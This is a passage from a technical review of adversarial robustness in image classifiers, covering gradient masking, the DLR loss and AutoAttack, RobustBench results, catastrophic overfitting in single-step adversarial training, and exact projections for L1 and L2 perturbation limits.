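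A better step size does not help if gradient masking has made the gradient useless, which can happen by accident. Atzmon and colleagues published a CIFAR-10 network in 2019 that classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. When Croce and Hein attacked it with the cross-entropy loss, all six fixed-step versions and Auto-PGD gave a robust accuracy of 78.94%. Other attacks lowered the robust accuracy to 40.22%.

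The cause was the size of the network's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. If the correct label's logit exceeds all the others by more than about 104, single-precision arithmetic rounds the other probabilities to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero, and so is its sign, so the image doesn't move. Cycle detection would end the run almost at once and count the image as robust. Dividing all the logits by a constant made PGD work on this network without changing any predicted label.

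To make the scale irrelevant, Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR = −(zᵧ − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

where zᵧ is the logit of the correct label. For logits of 10, 6 and 2, with the first label correct, the loss is −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all three by 1,000 gives the same answer. The loss is positive only if the prediction is wrong.

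The loss an attack uses can determine whether a network appears robust. Pang and colleagues trained a network with a different loss function, without adversarial training, and reported 31.4% accuracy. The network kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD on cross-entropy but 0.00% against Auto-PGD on a targeted form of DLR.

Other defences make the gradient even less useful to an attacker. In 2020, Xiao and colleagues published a network with a discontinuous activation function and reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Auto-PGD reduced this to 32.34%, whereas Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. A longer combination of the two attacks has since lowered it to 7.40%, according to RobustBench. A random search should not beat an attacker who has the exact gradient, so when it does, gradient masking is a likely cause. Square Attack was the strongest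 attack, or tied for strongest, on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, which is consistent with the flat thresholds in the 2017 MNIST network.

Random components in a network also cause difficulty, because a single gradient may reflect chance. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at the same image before each step, a technique they credit to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's 2018 work on defences that obscure gradients. Croce and Hein's attacks reduced the accuracy of ME-Net, a randomised defence from 2019, from the reported 40.8% to 18.2%.

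### AutoAttack

Since different attacks fail on different models, Croce and Hein combined four of them, with all settings fixed, into AutoAttack:

| Attack | What it does | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | lowers confidence in the correct label | 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | aims at nine wrong labels in turn | 9 × 100 steps |
| FAB, targeted | looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels | 9 × 100 steps |
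| Square Attack | random search without gradients | 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. On CIFAR-10, the nine targets are all the wrong labels. On datasets with more classes, they are the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.

In tests on 49 deterministic models from published defences, AutoAttack found, for 48 of them, a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. On the other model, AutoAttack was 0.03 points behind an evaluation that had used 180 restarts of 200 steps. Each of AutoAttack's four component attacks did badly on at least one model. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind the best of the four on at least one model, and even targeted DLR, the most reliable, was once almost 12 points behind.

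A defence can resist a fixed attack and still be vulnerable to others. Croce and colleagues therefore treat AutoAttack as a minimum test on their RobustBench leaderboard and invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. The leaderboard's rules also restrict randomised models and models that run an optimisation loop while classifying, because these features often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness.

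### Conflicting figures for Auto-PGD

Doldo and colleagues dispute that Auto-PGD is the stronger attack. They compared it with fixed-step PGD that restarts from a new random point whenever it detects a loop. Both attacks used the cross-entropy loss and up to 500 steps per image. The last column gives the AutoAttack result from RobustBench.

| Model | Auto-PGD | Fixed-step PGD with jumps | AutoAttack |
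|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing, EDM (CIFAR-100) | 56.48% | 45.03% | 38.72% |
| XCiT-L12 (CIFAR-100) | 38.46% | 38.68% | 35.08% |
| WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 48.41% | 47.85% | 42.67% |
| Adaptive smoothing, TRADES (CIFAR-100) | 51.01% | 40.33% | 35.15% |
| Carmon2019 (CIFAR-10) | 69.35% | 61.92% | 59.53% |
| XCiT-L12 (CIFAR-10) | 70.09% | 58.78% | 57.58% |
| PreActResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 58.38% | 59.34% | 56.66% |

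Fixed steps were better on five of the seven models, by more than seven points on four. One suggested explanation is that Auto-PGD needs retuning for new architectures, but Carmon2019 was already the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 study, where Croce and Hein attacked it with the same loss, budget and number of steps. They measured a robust accuracy of 61.47% under Auto-PGD and 61.86% under fixed steps of ε/4.

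The two papers' results for fixed-step PGD are within 0.1 points of each other, but their Auto-PGD results differ by 7.9 points. Random starts can't explain a gap of almost 800 images out of 10,000, especially as a single run of 100 steps gave 61.74% in 2020, so the two figures can't both be measurements of the same attack. Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is better evidence of what Auto-PGD can do. Doldo and colleagues most likely made an error in running Auto-PGD, at least on some of the models, but the published numbers aren't enough to identify it.

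Their other criticism is fair, because the fixed-step PGD in the 2020 comparison wasted steps in loops, and jumping out of them lets it try more starting points with the same compute. But the benefit is small. Jumping lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points compared with stopping at the loop. On Carmon2019 the gain was 0.10 points, less than the 0.39 by which Auto-PGD beat fixed steps in 2020.

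Speed is the better argument for cycle detection. On the CIFAR-100 XCiT-L12, the attack without jumps took about 160,000 steps on images that did not fool the model, compared with 1.9 million for Auto-PGD, and came within half a point of Auto-PGD's result. Doldo and colleagues recommend running it first and using slower attacks only on the images that still do not fool the model. This loses nothing, since an image that has already fooled the model needs no further attack. Stopping after the fast attack would be riskier. Its results were within one point of AutoAttack's on four of the five ImageNet models, but overestimated robustness by up to three points on CIFAR-10 and more than six on CIFAR-100.

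### What loss curves can reveal

Researchers often plot the loss during an attack to judge whether PGD has run long enough. If the curve is still rising, more steps will probably help. A flat curve is harder to interpret. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at each of seven step sizes, and the average loss always levelled off below Auto-PGD's final value. An average over many images also looks flat when the individual runs are looping.

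In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) tested whether such curves can also show how robust a model is. Durgule trained three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. One had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The attack was 20 steps of PGD with a step size of ε/4, using three random starts to measure accuracy and one to record the curves.

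| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves under attacks at ε = 0.1, ending at averages of 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracy at ε = 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish robust models from weak ones. However, the two networks are almost equally robust at ε = 0.1, so similar curves are expected there. Curves recorded at ε = 0.2 would have been a fairer test. The experiment does show that a loss curve recorded at one budget may not reveal a sharp drop in accuracy at a larger one, but the same is true of robust accuracy measured at one budget.

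The step at which each image first fools the model separated the three networks more clearly, and Durgule prefers it as a measure. The separation is partly true by definition, since the images that survive all 20 steps are the ones that count towards robust accuracy. The steadiness of the gradient's direction does not show whether a model is robust. The average cosine similarity between gradients in the first steps of the attack was 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and only 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2, yet the second network was at least as robust at both budgets.

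### The best CIFAR-10 results

At a budget of 8/255, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack. In April 2026, the leader on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and 93.68% on clean images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues presented this large network in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), and added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

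MeanSparse, the second-place entry, shows why adaptive attacks matter. It adds an operation to the leading network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first. An adaptive version of Auto-PGD, which replaces the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, reduced the score to 73.10%, below that of the leading network without the operation.

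The leaderboard is incomplete. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on it in July, none published after 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, trained mostly on synthetic images. The model has no added component like MeanSparse's, so there is less reason to expect a similar drop under an adaptive attack.

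*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure, 76.63%, for a randomised network without adversarial training. This figure is not directly comparable because it was measured with the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which averaged gradients over 20 passes. It may also be too high, since all nine evaluations of randomised defences in the 2020 study gave lower accuracy than originally reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

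Bartoldson and colleagues estimate from the effects of model size and training data that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study, they showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the images no longer matched their original labels, even though every colour value was within eight levels of its value in the clean image.

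## Single-step training: what happens when the budget clip is dropped

Adversarial training is about four times faster with a single sign step than with seven-step PGD, because it needs two gradients per batch of images instead of eight. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports that one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 25 seconds with a single step and 105 seconds with PGD.

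The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on single-step FGSM images failed completely under PGD. Wong and colleagues found that such networks often become fairly robust at first and then suddenly lose their robustness, which they called catastrophic overfitting.

### A sudden collapse

In catastrophic overfitting, a network still resists the single-step attack used in training, but its accuracy under PGD falls to almost zero. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a typical case on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 25 batches and found that the drop took only 75 batches. Accuracy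 on clean images rose during the collapse, so the problem was not visible in either clean accuracy or the training loss.

After the collapse, a full FGSM step of ε is less likely to fool the network than a shorter step in the same direction. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) shows this by plotting the network's predictions along that direction. PGD can stop at the shorter distances, which single-step training never tests.

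### A random start, a longer step and a clip

Wong and colleagues changed the training attack in two ways. They started from a random point within the budget and lengthened the step to 1.25ε:

```
d = random number between −ε and ε, for each colour value
d = d + 1.25ε · sign(gradient at x + d)
d = clip(d)
```

In one experiment, ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with different versions of the single-step attack. Each network was then tested with 50-step PGD, using ten restarts and an L-infinity budget of 8/255.

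| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Step of ε from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Step of ε from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Step of 1.25ε from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Step of 2ε from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The main result was a network with 45% robust accuracy after six minutes of training, compared with about 83 hours for the 2017 method on the same hardware. Most of the speedup came from a faster learning-rate schedule, half-precision arithmetic and a different network. With the same schedule and arithmetic, PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes.

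The clip has a large effect on these training images. Suppose ε is 8 levels, the step is 10 and the gradient is positive. A value that starts at −5 moves to +5 and stays there. A value that starts at +3 moves to +13, and the clip returns it to +8. Every start above −2 ends at the bound, and these starts make up 10 of the 16 levels in the interval, so a value reaches the bound with probability 0.625. The other values end up spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε, with an average of 0.625ε. The average change is therefore

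0.625 × ε + 0.375 × 0.625ε ≈ 0.86ε.

Without the budget clip, the mean absolute perturbation per pixel would be 1.25ε, assuming that pixel-range clipping has no effect and that the sign of the gradient does not depend on the random start.

The version that collapsed used a step of 2ε, which is large enough to take every value to a bound wherever it started. After the clip, the size of the change no longer depends on the random starting point, and only its sign still can.

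### Is variety or size the reason?

Wong and colleagues suggested that training fails when the perturbations lack variety. FGSM started from the clean image changes nearly every value by exactly ε, so the network may learn to resist only changes of that size. A random start also produces intermediate changes.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this in PGD training by setting the change to every pixel value to +ε or −ε after each ten-step attack, which removed the intermediate changes. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so PGD training does not need intermediate changes. This is weaker evidence about single-step training, where the attack is much less reliable.

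Their own explanation was that the random start and clip make the perturbation smaller, with a root-mean-square change of about 0.89ε, or 7.1 levels at a budget of 8. A linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances. To test this explanation, they trained with plain FGSM, using a step of 7 levels and no randomness. Robust accuracy was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Both methods used early stopping, which selects a version of the network saved before any collapse.

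A random start only moves the problem to larger budgets. In the experiments, it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255.

To find a better remedy, they measured gradient alignment, the average cosine similarity between the gradient at a clean image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. If the loss is linear within the budget, the two gradients are identical and the alignment is 1. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the gradient at the clean image had become almost useless for predicting the gradient elsewhere in the feasible box.

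They could trace the cause in a tiny network with four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such a filter in deep networks, so they proposed a general remedy called GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low alignment to the training loss:

penalty = λ · (1 − cosine similarity of the two gradients),

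where λ sets its strength. GradAlign prevented the collapse even at 16/255. However, reducing the penalty requires differentiating the gradients themselves, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM.

### Stronger noise and no budget clip

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, proposed a cheaper method called N-FGSM. They treat the noise as a change to the training image, like a random crop or flip, and not as part of the attack. The attack then starts from the noisy image, so there is no reason to keep the result close to the clean one. With η for the noise, the training image is

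z = x + η + ε·sign(gradient at x + η),

where each entry of η is a random number between −2ε and 2ε. The method does not clip z to the budget.

Their pseudocode does not clip to the valid pixel range either. The program may still do so, just as the 2017 PGD code applied a range clip that the formula left out.

The table compares the perturbations used in training, under the same assumptions as before. "Movement" is the average change in the direction of the gradient's sign.

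| Training attack | Movement | Root-mean-square change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00ε | 1.00ε | ε |
| Random-start FGSM | 0.86ε | 0.89ε | ε |
| Random-start FGSM without the clip | 1.25ε | 1.38ε | 2.25ε |
| N-FGSM | 1.00ε | 1.53ε | 3ε |

N-FGSM was more stable than the other methods, even though half of the values in its images are outside the budget. If a small perturbation were essential, N-FGSM should have collapsed sooner. De Jorge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several budgets and tested each network at its training budget, using PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

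| Method | Relative cost | 4/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 67.11% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random-start FGSM | 1 | 66.12% | 46.08% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GradAlign | 3 | 67.13% | 48.14% | 40.75% | 34.51% | 26.64% |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 67.09% | 48.12% | 41.56% | 36.43% | 27.67% |
| Ten-step PGD | 5.5 | 68.29% | 51.33% | 45.02% | 39.93% | 32.22% |

PGD training computes eleven gradients per batch, compared with two for N-FGSM. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, N-FGSM kept 44.36% accuracy and GradAlign 44.11%. N-FGSM's default settings did not always work. A wider network needed noise of ±4ε at 16/255, and some runs on photographs of house numbers needed stronger noise or a shorter step.

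On ImageNet, N-FGSM improved only slightly on random-start FGSM. At 6/255, it reached 17.12% robust accuracy, compared with 16.49% for random-start FGSM and 0.08% for FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had instead found that random-start FGSM collapsed at this budget but FGSM did not. They had not repeated the run with other random seeds because of the computation required, so chance could explain the disagreement.

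### Separating the clip from the step and the noise

N-FGSM differs from random-start FGSM in its noise, its step size and its lack of a clip, so comparing the two does not show which change matters. De Jorge and colleagues therefore trained networks with and without the clip at ε = 8/255. Clipping lowered robust accuracy, and the drop was larger with stronger noise. They explain that the clip undoes part of the gradient step, which leaves a perturbation closer to random noise. With noise of ±2ε and a step of ε, clipping reduces the average movement along the gradient from ε to 0.5ε.

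Their other results allow a more exact comparison. The four networks below all had noise of ±ε during training.

| Step | Clip | Movement | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75ε | no | 0.75ε | 85.03% | 44.44% |
| 1.25ε | yes | 0.86ε | 84.05% | 46.08% |
| ε | no | 1.00ε | 81.57% | 48.16% |
| 1.25ε | no | 1.25ε | 77.32% | 49.68% |

With a step of 1.25ε, dropping the clip raised robust accuracy by 3.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 6.7. Linear interpolation between the results for 0.75ε and ε gives 46.1% robust accuracy and 83.5% clean accuracy at a movement of 0.86ε, close to what de Jorge and colleagues measured for the clipped network. For this network and budget, the clip seems to matter mainly because it shortens the step, so a shorter step without a clip should give about the same result.

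Without noise or a clip, training with a step of ε gave 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Adding noise of ±0.5ε, still without a clip, raised this to 47.93%. Longer steps needed more noise. Training with a step of 1.25ε collapsed with noise of ±0.5ε but worked with ±ε, and training with a step of 1.5ε collapsed even with ±ε. Noise cannot replace the attack, however, because training on noise alone gave little robustness at larger budgets.

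Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion by simplifying GradAlign in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*. They reduced it until only the noise on the images remained, and found that this noise was enough to prevent the collapse.

The clip also affects when the collapse occurs. A year before N-FGSM, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli removed only the budget clip from random-start FGSM. Robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and the largest budget without a collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255. The perturbations were larger without the clip, so their size cannot be the whole explanation. The clip may remove useful noise. It returns 62.5% of the values to the bound, and each of these ends with a change of exactly ε, whatever its random start. That would make the variety explanation partly right for single-step training, but nobody in these studies tested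 it separately from step length.

### Why the evaluation must still clip

A training attack may use images outside the budget because its only purpose is to produce a good network. At ε = 8/255, N-FGSM trains on changes of up to 24 levels. An evaluation has to stay within the budget because it measures robustness to changes of at most ε. If the test attack also skipped the budget clip, some of its successes would depend on larger changes. The measured accuracy could then fall below the true robust accuracy, so it would no longer be an upper bound. De Jorge and colleagues kept the usual budget in their tests.

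Comparisons should also include competing methods trained with a larger budget than the test budget. Training GradAlign at 12/255 raised its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 48.14% to 50.60% but lowered its clean accuracy from 81.90% to 73.29%. N-FGSM trained at 12/255 reached 50.23% robust and 71.46% clean accuracy, so its only advantage was speed. Random-start FGSM collapsed at that training budget.

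### Fast training in 2025 and 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods using the same network, training schedule and data. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Robust accuracy | Standard deviation between runs | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 0.30 | 33 minutes |
| Random-start FGSM | 43.09% | 5.33 | 32 minutes |
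| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 0.41 | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 0.62 | 94 minutes |
| LIET | 49.99% | 0.15 | 43 minutes |
| PGD training | 50.49% | 0.15 | 117 minutes |

FGSM does not score zero here because the benchmark keeps the version of each network that did best against PGD on separate validation images, and that version can predate a collapse. All six methods also average the network's weights over many updates. Without this averaging, PGD training scored 44.33%, less than N-FGSM. LIET, which removes label information during training, is a 2025 method by Pan, Yao and two others, so they were partly judging their own work.

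The collapse still has no agreed explanation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network responds to a hidden trigger pattern in the image. Both accounts describe what changes inside the network, and both could be true.

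Some newer remedies leave the attack unchanged. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) replaces the training loss with an upper bound that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The paper reports better robustness when this is added to existing fast methods.

Pan explains the collapse in terms of the weights. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD, so minimizing the loss did little to reverse the change. The averaged weights stayed robust throughout, so Pan resets the network to them whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops sharply. The reset is not enough for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts too, so Pan combines it with a loss that keeps the outputs on clean and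 attacked images similar. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs with this loss collapsed without the reset, and none collapsed with it. Accuracy under AutoAttack with both averaged 50.45%, level with PGD training in the benchmark.

Pan's training attack keeps the budget clip. It starts every value at +0.5ε or −0.5ε, takes a step of ε and clips the result, so about half of the values end at the bound and the rest at half the budget. Dropping the clip takes little compute and makes single-step training more stable, but it is not necessary for matching PGD training.

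## Adding a limit on total change or on the number of changed pixels

Clipping is an exact projection in the attacks described so far because their limits apply to each colour value separately. Under a limit on the total change (L1), its Euclidean length (L2) or the number of changed pixels (L0), how much one value can change depends on the changes to the others. An attack that enforces such a limit and the valid range one after the other still produces a permitted image, but often not the one nearest to the image being projected.

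### A shared total and the valid range

Early L1 versions of PGD, such as the 2019 attack SLIDE, first moved the image to the nearest point within the L1 limit, ignoring the valid pixel range, and then clipped it to that range. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein showed that this sequential projection weakens the attack.

For example, suppose a bright pixel is at 0.9, a grey pixel is at 0.5, and the L1 limit is 0.5. A gradient step moves them to (1.4, 0.8), a change of (0.5, 0.3) that totals 0.8. The nearest point within the L1 limit subtracts 0.15 from each change, leaving (0.35, 0.15). That puts the bright pixel at 1.25, so the range clip lowers it to 1. The final change is (0.1, 0.15), which leaves half of the limit unused.

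The joint projection gives (0.1, 0.3). The bright pixel can rise by only 0.1 before it is white, which leaves more than enough of the limit for the grey pixel's whole change. The sequential method allocated 0.35 of the limit to the bright pixel and reduced the grey pixel's change to keep the total within the limit.

Clipping to the range first happens to give the right answer here, but it fails if the limit is 0.3:

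| Method | Change | Total | Distance from the proposed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 limit, then range | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.15 | 0.472 |
| Range, then L1 limit | (0.05, 0.25) | 0.30 | 0.453 |
| Joint projection | (0.10, 0.20) | 0.30 | 0.412 |

### One threshold for every value

Let aᵢ be the size of the proposed change to a value, and rᵢ its room, meaning the distance from its clean level to the end of the valid range in the direction of the change. The joint projection keeps the direction and sets the size to

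wᵢ = max(0, min(aᵢ − λ, rᵢ)).

The threshold λ is the same for every value. If λ = 0 gives a total within the limit, the projection is just a range clip, as in the example with a limit of 0.5. Otherwise, λ increases until the total equals the limit.

A value's shortfall, aᵢ − wᵢ, is how far it stops short of its proposed position. Giving a value slightly more of the limit reduces the squared distance in proportion to its shortfall. If two partly moved values had different shortfalls, shifting some of the limit to the one with the larger shortfall would bring the image closer to the proposed point. At the nearest point, all partly moved values therefore have the same shortfall, λ, which is why one threshold is enough. A value at the end of its range can have a larger shortfall because it has no room left, and a value with a proposed change smaller than λ stays at its clean level. In the table's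 joint projection, λ is 0.1, and the grey pixel stops 0.1 short and the bright pixel 0.4 short.

Finding λ takes little computation. The total change decreases piecewise linearly as λ rises, and its slope can change only where λ equals some aᵢ or aᵢ − rᵢ. A CIFAR-10 image has at most 6,144 such points. A program sorts them, finds the segment where the total change reaches the limit, and solves one linear equation. This takes O(d log d) time for d colour values, which grows only slightly faster than the size of the image. Croce and Hein note that projecting onto the L1 limit alone has the same complexity, so the sequential method has no real advantage in speed.

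### What clipping afterwards loses

Lemma 2.1 of *Mind the Box* compares the two results for any proposed point. Projecting onto the L1 limit and then clipping never gives a larger total change than the joint projection. It gives a strictly smaller one if the proposed total exceeds the limit, the L1 projection leaves the valid range, and one of these conditions holds:

- The joint projection uses the whole limit.
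- The step proposed a valid new level for at least one value.

Applying the L1 projection and then the range clip never changes a value more than the joint projection does. The L1 projection alone counts changes outside the valid range, so it needs a threshold at least as high as the joint one. A higher threshold cannot increase any value's change, and the range clip cannot restore what the threshold removed.

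An attack can still reach every permitted image, since both methods leave a permitted image unchanged, although Croce and Hein describe part of the allowed set as hidden from the attack. But steps with the sequential method tend to end well inside the set, while the highest losses are probably on its boundary. In a simulation with random images, the sequential method ended far inside the L1 limit when a step changed fewer than about 50 values, while the joint projection stayed on the boundary. The effect is largest for steps that change few values, because they move each one further. A total change of 12, the usual L1 limit on CIFAR-10, moves each value by 0.39 if the step divides it among 31 values, as SLIDE would, but by only 0.02 if it divides it among 614.

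They ran four L1 attacks with each projection on two CIFAR-10 networks, using 1,000 images and 100 steps. The joint projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost every case. The improvement was slight for the two older attacks and larger for the two versions of their own attack, especially on a network trained against L2 attacks.

The valid range also changes the best step for a linear loss. With only an L1 limit of 12, the best step puts the entire change on the value with the largest gradient entry. When colour values must stay between 0 and 1, the best step moves that value to the end of its range, then the value with the next largest entry, and so on until it has used up the limit. If clean values are spread evenly over the range, each can move by 0.5 on average, so the step changes about 24 values (the exact expected number is 24.7).

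Changing so few values at a time would be slow in an attack of 100 steps, so the L1 version of Auto-PGD changes a fifth of all values in each step at first and fewer later. Its stronger variant spends 60% of its steps searching within limits of 36 and then 24, and projects the result onto the real limit of 12. It gave a lower robust accuracy than SLIDE on 11 of 12 CIFAR-10 networks, by 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points. These gains come from the projection, the step sizes and the choice of values together, so they overstate what the joint projection contributes alone.

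The new attack also made L1 adversarial training work. Earlier researchers had reported that a network trained on L1 PGD images kept less than 8% accuracy at a limit of 12, a failure much like catastrophic overfitting. A network trained with ten steps of L1 Auto-PGD kept 60.3% accuracy under an L1 version of AutoAttack, compared with 51.9% for the best earlier network. Croce and Hein suspect that older attacks provide too little variety for training because they always change about the same number of values, but they left testing this to later work.

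### The L2 limit

Projecting onto an L2 limit multiplies every change by the same factor so that the total length fits. Liang and colleagues note that clipping to the valid range and then projecting onto the limit at least gives a permitted image. The projection keeps each value in range because it moves the value back towards its clean level, which is valid. The opposite order also gives a permitted image, since the range clip can only shorten a change.

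Both orders can miss the nearest permitted point. Take the same two pixels with an L2 limit of 0.25 and a proposed change of (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Scaling to the limit first halves the change to (0.15, 0.20), and the range clip then reduces it to (0.10, 0.20), which is 0.283 from the proposed change. Clipping first gives (0.10, 0.40), which then shrinks to about (0.06, 0.24), at a distance of 0.287. The nearest permitted change is about (0.10, 0.23), at a distance of 0.263, with the bright pixel at white and the grey pixel using the rest of the limit.

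The joint projection again requires finding one number, here a common factor of at least 1. It divides every change by this factor, clips each result to its allowed range, and adjusts the factor until the L2 length is within budget. Skipping this search usually causes a smaller error than under L1, because a typical L2 budget on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which changes each of the 3,072 values by only 0.009, or about two brightness levels, when spread evenly.

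### An L1 limit with a cap on each value

An L1 limit lets an attack turn a few black pixels white, which is easy to see. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) asked how well L1 attacks still work when no single value may change by more than a cap, c. Their permitted set combines the L1 limit with a feasible box whose budget is c.

The cap limits each value's room to c or the distance to the end of the valid range, whichever is smaller. The projection still uses the same formula for wᵢ. Shirian and colleagues find λ by bisection instead of sorting. They start with the interval from 0 to the largest proposed change and halve it 32 times, each time keeping the half that contains λ, which narrows the interval by a factor of about four billion.

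They tested three attacks, L1 Auto-PGD, SLIDE and FMN (which searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an image), on six networks without adversarial training. The L1 limit was 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 20 on ImageNet. For each of the 18 combinations of attack and network, they tried caps from 64/255 down to 2/255 to find the tightest one that kept at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. The table gives the results for L1 Auto-PGD. Success rates count only images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

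| Images | Network | Success without a cap | Tightest cap that kept 95% | Success with that cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 96.04% | 16/255 | 92.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 96.91% | 8/255 | 93.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 97.48% | 8/255 | 93.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 97.38% | 2/255 | 98.26% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 89.03% | 4/255 | 84.99% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | 63.50% | 4/255 | 67.25% |

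All 18 combinations met the 95% target at a cap of 32/255 or tighter, and 11 of them met it at 8/255 or tighter. The median success was 97% of the original, but the selection rule guarantees at least 95%, so the tightness of the caps is more informative. With an L1 limit of 4 and a cap of 8/255, an attack can change 128 values by eight levels each, or more values by less. An ordinary L-infinity attack at 8/255 can make a total change 24 times as large. A small part of the usual L-infinity budget is enough to attack these undefended networks.

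The capped attacks also spread their changes more widely. Shirian and colleagues measured this with the effective support, which is the squared sum of the absolute changes divided by the sum of their squares. If n values change equally and the rest stay the same, it equals n. They compared capped and uncapped L1 Auto-PGD perturbations with the same total change on the same CIFAR-10 images. The cap lowered the median largest change from 0.306 to 0.063 and raised the median effective support from 37 to 90. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 also reduced the median LPIPS distance from the clean image by 68%.

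Two of the networks in the table appear easier to fool with a cap than without one. The uncapped search must have missed some successful perturbations, since every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap. On ViT-B/16, the success rate rose from 63.50% without a cap to 78.75% at 32/255, so the 67.25% at 4/255 is only 85% of the best result found. The SLIDE comparison is also weakened by a difference in projections. The uncapped version kept SLIDE's original projection and the capped version used the joint one, so a better projection may have offset some of the harm from the cap.

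To show that the attack must enforce the cap during the search, the paper compares attacks that do this with attacks that clip the perturbation to the cap only after the search. Both used 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, a ResNet-18 and a cap of 16/255.

| Attack | Success when clipping only at the end | Success with projection at every step |
|---|---|---|
| L1 Auto-PGD | 46.72% | 92.21% |
| FMN | 3.83% | 91.94% |

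Suppose an attack uses its total-change limit of 4 by changing 20 values by 0.2 each. Clipping each change to 16/255 leaves a total change of only 1.25, and because the search has ended, it cannot move the other 2.75 to new values. FMN probably fails almost completely because it looks for perturbations that only just change the label, so removing part of a perturbation changes the label back. The comparison doesn't show how much better the joint projection is than a sequential projection at every step, because a search using sequential projection could also respond to the cap.

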